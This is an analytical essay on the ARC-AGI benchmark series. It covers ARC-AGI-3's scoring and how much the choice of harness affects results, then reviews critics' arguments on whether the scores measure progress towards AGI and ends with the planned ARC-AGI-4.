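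Soon after the launch of *ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News poster relayed complaints from the X user scaling01 that the baseline was the second-best human player and that the score doesn't show how many levels a model completed. The second complaint still applies. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level of every game in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, which a reader could easily mistake for failing three-quarters of the test.

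The ARC Prize Foundation partly accepted the criticism of its baseline. In April 2026 it changed the baseline to the median player on each level, explaining that an unlucky early choice in one game could put the old one out of reach. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115% so that one poor level would not spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. The new baseline is still fairly demanding because the median includes only people who completed the level.

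The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the advertised human score of 100% isn't on the same scale as the machine scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the Foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because only 42% of plays ended in a full solution.

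*ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring as a way to penalise trial and error, since a system that needed twice as many actions as people would otherwise still get half marks. That is reasonable, and trying actions blindly does earn almost nothing. But the score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason at any length, or write a program that simulates the game and search inside that, without using an action.

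OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer moves than most people, but at many times the cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 for each game they attempted.

### Which harness measures the model?

The largest swings in ARC-AGI-3 scores have come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Foundation wanted every model to use the same plain harness. It argued that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help designed for the test, and that such help doesn't carry over to new games. It cited a Duke University harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game.

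In July 2026 OpenAI replied that the plain harness was holding back its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

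OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the Foundation tested it with both the standard harness and a "provider adapter", and it now publishes both scores. The adapter preserves a model's reasoning and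 compacts long conversations, while the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

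Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, noted that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. She also criticised the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. News coverage, including her own outlet's, had presented the scores as directly comparable.

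She is right about the comparison, but her headline overstates the case. GPT-5.6 also had its reasoning preserved when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra, with similar help, scored more than twice as much on harder ones, so most of that difference must come from the model. OpenAI's explanation still doesn't easily account for the result with no reasoning effort, because there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Perhaps the model reasoned in its visible replies, or the better handling of the game record explains most of the result.

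The adapter score seems the better guide to what a model can do, because the human testers could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier and the adapter contains no hints about the games. The standard score measures more narrowly how well a model performs when it must write down everything it will need later. It is useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, though those conditions may suit one company's training better than another's. The choice of score also affects the gaps between models, with GPT-6.2 Astra leading Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapter.

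Harnesses that developers build for the games deserve more suspicion. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had already happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, without any change to its weights. But the developers could study these games because they were public, and they reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. The Foundation had already shown how little a public score can mean when it released a harness that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

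The Foundation's stronger claim, that special preparation doesn't carry over to unseen games, has held up less well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Competitors build systems for these games and run them on hidden ones. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who had built the Duke harness, won the paper prize for letting a model search its complete game history with code. Good preparation evidently helps with new games of the same kind, so the Foundation has reason to keep such scores separate from those of general-purpose models.

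## Does a high or low score say anything about AGI?

Even if a model solved every ARC-AGI puzzle with no special practice or help from its harness, it would be hard to say what else the model could do. The puzzles sample a small part of what people can learn, and many problems people face are nothing like these puzzles.

### Problems that come already framed

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) concludes for this reason that ARC-AGI can't measure progress towards AGI. The paper responds to o3's record on the first version of the benchmark. Pfister and Jud both work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

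Pfister and Jud split problem-solving into exploration, finding a useful way to frame a problem, and exploitation, finding the best answer within that frame. Someone planning a long journey might first decide to compare routes by money and time, and then look for the best one. They think the framing is often the harder part, and in the grid puzzles the designer has already done it. Every task is to find the simplest rule, built from a small set of basic operations, that turns each input into its output.

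Each test grid also has exactly one correct answer, so a solver can check possible rules against the demonstrations before it submits anything, and can discard as many failures as its computing budget allows. In much of life, failed attempts have consequences. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving error can cause a serious accident. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but Pfister and Jud think this works only where the relevant conditions are already known.

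They overstate how much checking helps. They write that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every demonstration, but in the earlier two-by-two puzzle, the left-hand-column rule does that and still fails the test. A solver also has to choose well among the rules that fit. The argument about framing is stronger, at least for the grid versions.

ARC-AGI-3 partly meets it, because the player has to work out the goal and wasted moves lower the score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand, used it to plan, and needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. So a system can build a working model of a world it has never seen, if that world is small and regular. But a designer chose each game's winning condition, and the player can be sure that a solution exists, while someone deciding how to rescue a failing business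 has no set winning condition and no guarantee of a solution.

Pfister and Jud also found gaps in Chollet's list of core knowledge. It leaves out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which several tasks use. It includes addition but not multiplication, which some tasks use. Multiplication can be derived from addition, but so can division and then prime numbers, and the list sets no limit on such derivations. The omissions look harmless in themselves, since any adult understands "red or blue", but Chollet's fairness argument depended on stating the priors in full. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the designers meant the public training tasks to expose solvers to every prior they need. That probably solves the practical problem, but it also means that part of the knowledge solvers are supposed to share comes from practice, which is harder to equalise than innate knowledge.

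Pfister and Jud sketch an alternative test in which a system must pursue goals in perhaps ten unfamiliar simulated worlds. It might build housing on Mars as a robot, produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe, or play a strategy game against people. No system would see the same world twice. They reject Chollet's view that the test should stay within the range of human abilities, because human assumptions could hold an AGI back. However, a world people can't understand has no human baseline, so a low score could result from either a weak system or an impossible task.

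### Inferring the method from the answer

Roitblat (2025) raises a different objection in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but a system that passes isn't necessarily generally intelligent. Inferring that it is would be a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares this to finding the cookie jar empty, which doesn't tell you who took the cookies.

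Roitblat describes how a system could pass ARC-AGI with people doing the thinking. A program generates all the grid patterns that fit the constraints, workers label the sensible ones and the transformations each could show, and the model reports what the workers decided. Taken literally, this is impossible, because even a 3×3 grid in ten colours has a billion possible patterns, and a 30×30 grid has 10^900. But developers can generate puzzles and check solutions by program, and the Foundation believes that something like this has happened, so a more realistic version of his worry still applies.

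His logical point means that a high score can't prove general intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. Medical tests and school exams also rely on inferring a cause from a result, and they are informative when other causes would seldom produce the same result. The strength of the evidence from ARC-AGI therefore depends on how often narrow systems do well, and on the grid puzzles they now do so fairly often. Vahdati and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the 37.6% that ARC Prize listed in December 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best verified commercial model, which could also write software and hold a conversation. The two models may not have been tested on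 the same tasks, but similar scores clearly don't imply similar breadth.

More broadly, Roitblat argues that people do the hard part of the work before the machine starts. He says AI has succeeded on well-structured problems, which have a defined starting point, a set of permitted moves and a clear criterion of success. He contrasts these with problems that call for insight, such as whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. Someone who didn't notice this could try arrangements for a very long time.

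Roitblat thought that current models could repeat insights they had read about but could not solve insight problems with no known answer. That claim is now out of date. Faisal mentions two results from 2026: OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Roitblat's point about structure holds up better, since mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely and a proof can be checked.

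### "Not an acid test"

Chollet and the Foundation can answer much of this by saying that they don't offer a high score as proof of AGI. When o3 set its record, Chollet called the result a breakthrough but added that ARC-AGI is "not an acid test for AGI", a remark that Pfister and Jud quote. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a July 2025 interview in Scientific American, the Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that ARC-AGI "does not measure AGI because it's still in a scoped domain", meaning that the learning it tests applies only to a limited area.

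The Foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn everything people can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Kamradt's more practical definition is that AGI has arrived when nobody can find problems that people can solve and AI cannot. On this view, a system that fails the test is not AGI, but passing shows only that one gap has closed.

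Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, is a test case. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, marked the model's launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard takes this to mean that people may one day date the era from about now, and notes that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. The Foundation said that Astra had surpassed the human baseline for efficient play, but in the same post it repeated its aim of measuring the remaining gap. Three months later it was planning another test, which would make little sense if it thought the gap had closed. Chollet does not appear to have published his own view on whether Astra is AGI.

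Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed too, partly because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world like those Astra wrote. But he denied that the score was "proof of AGI". He expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thought the key question was how robust its world-modelling is.

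The Foundation is right to be cautious, given its own definition of AGI. People can learn things as different as comforting a child and running a kitchen, and a few dozen grid games can't cover that range. The definition also requires human-level efficiency, which ARC-AGI-3 measures only by counting moves.

### Can a low score rule out general ability?

The claim that passing ARC-AGI is necessary for AGI has become harder to defend over the past year. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI points out that by then the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem open since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

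This is consistent with the Foundation's definition. A brilliant mathematician who couldn't learn a simple game would lack a skill that most people can acquire, and Kamradt calls systems "spiky intelligence" when they excel at expert exams but can't generalise as well as humans. But the example shows that a system can score very low and still have extraordinary ability elsewhere.

GPT-5.6 was probably also able to learn the games. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it came within about ten points of OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the public games, and it did far better with the harness that Zeng and colleagues built for them. OpenAI adds that the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that gave it only the screen images, and had beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its knowledge cutoff. The test conditions evidently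 explain much of why it scored only 7.8%.

Any conclusion about AGI also depends on what score counts as a pass. If general intelligence required a score close to 100%, most of the Foundation's human testers would lack it. A blind person couldn't play the on-screen version at all, but nobody would conclude anything about their intelligence from that. A more sensible requirement is that a system with its normal memory and tools should learn the games about as well as an ordinary person. GPT-5.6 came close to that on the public games. A model that stayed near zero under several reasonable set-ups would give much better grounds for ruling out general ability.

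### Moving goalposts

In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Kamradt's statement that it does not measure AGI sounds much weaker, and two harder versions have followed the original. Someone might understandably accuse the Foundation of moving the goalposts.

The Foundation hasn't steadily narrowed its claims, however. Late in 2025, a few months after Kamradt's interview, ARC Prize's home page described ARC-AGI as a benchmark "which measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the narrower aim of measuring "the frontier of agentic intelligence". One can reconcile these statements, because a test might measure an ingredient of general intelligence even if no score on it would show that AGI had arrived. But the Foundation chose to put "AGI" in the test's name and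 to call itself "The North Star to AGI", so it bears some responsibility when people take a high score to mean that a system is AGI.

The timing of the new versions counts against the simplest form of the accusation, that they began as excuses for a defeat. Vahdati and colleagues date the announcement of ARC-AGI-2 to 2022, two years before o3's record. The Foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved.

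The Foundation's defence follows from Kamradt's practical definition of AGI as the point when no problems remain that people can solve and AI can't. On that definition, the benchmark's only task is to find such problems, so each new version should test what machines still do badly. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and the transformations had statistical regularities that a system could exploit, so the designers built longer chains of dependent steps into the second version. Roitblat also defends changing the test. He thinks that what people call moving the goalposts is a tacit admission that solving a problem doesn't show that the solver used general intelligence.

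Choosing puzzles that people solve and machines don't is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it makes a low opening score unsurprising. This objection is an inference from the test's design, and no prominent critic appears to have pressed it. If people can solve half of 1,000 puzzles and a machine can solve half, with no connection between the two halves, there will be about 250 that people solve and the machine doesn't. On a test made only of those, people would start at 100% and the machine at 0%, although the two were equally good across the full set.

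The Foundation selects less crudely, but it keeps only games that people have finished, and it designs them with the weaknesses of current models in mind. The Decoder attributed the opening scores of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to the test stripping away the models' biggest advantages. Such a score is good evidence that a weakness exists, which is all that Kamradt's definition requires, but it is little evidence of how far AI is from human ability overall. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so either the weakness was shallower than the opening score suggested or the models had improved very quickly.

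### Do the scores track anything else?

Even if ARC-AGI is not a test of AGI, its scores would be useful if they predicted other abilities. In 2019, Chollet proposed studying whether they do, but systematic evidence is still scarce.

The ARC Prize Foundation's best example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It says that ARC-AGI "pinpointed the arrival" of these systems in 2024. That seems fair, since scores had been low for five years and then jumped with a real change in how models worked. But this is only one episode, and the Foundation picked it out afterwards.

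Scores on one version of ARC-AGI don't reliably predict scores on another. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, and took this as a sign of a basic weakness in combining rules. Their own figures show smaller drops for the best models, from 96% to 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and from 93% to 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those scores date from early 2026, and in March every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness accounts for some of that drop, but anyone who took a high ARC-AGI-2 score as a sign of general learning ability would have expected higher scores.

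The evidence is mixed on whether ARC-AGI scores reflect abilities outside the series. Faisal reports that the Foundation links the mathematical proofs of 2026 to ARC-AGI-3 because both draw on goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration. That may be true, but GPT-5.6 solved a conjecture with an official score of 7.8%, so the score was a poor guide to mathematical ability in that case.

OpenAI's definition of AGI includes a standard for economic work. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, notes that the company reported no result for the model on GDPval, a test of such work. Astra's near-perfect game score therefore came without the result most relevant to OpenAI's definition.

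### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

The Foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, whereas existing tests reward applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The Foundation thinks AI showed in 2026 that it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them, so the remaining challenge is to formalise them. This is close to what Pfister and Jud meant by exploration, so the new version could answer their main objection if it works.

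Invention will be difficult to score. A grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a winning state, but a new idea may be good in a way the test's designers didn't foresee. Roitblat doubted that any benchmark could capture that kind of innovation. If the designers fix the acceptable answers in advance, they are again testing whether a system can solve problems that have already been framed for it. If they don't, someone has to judge the answers, and judges may disagree or reward work that merely looks original.

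The human baseline may also be a problem. The Foundation has so far kept only tasks that at least two ordinary people could complete, usually within minutes, but few people produce new ideas on demand. The designers will have to find small inventions that most people can manage, or give up the principle that the tasks should be easy for humans.
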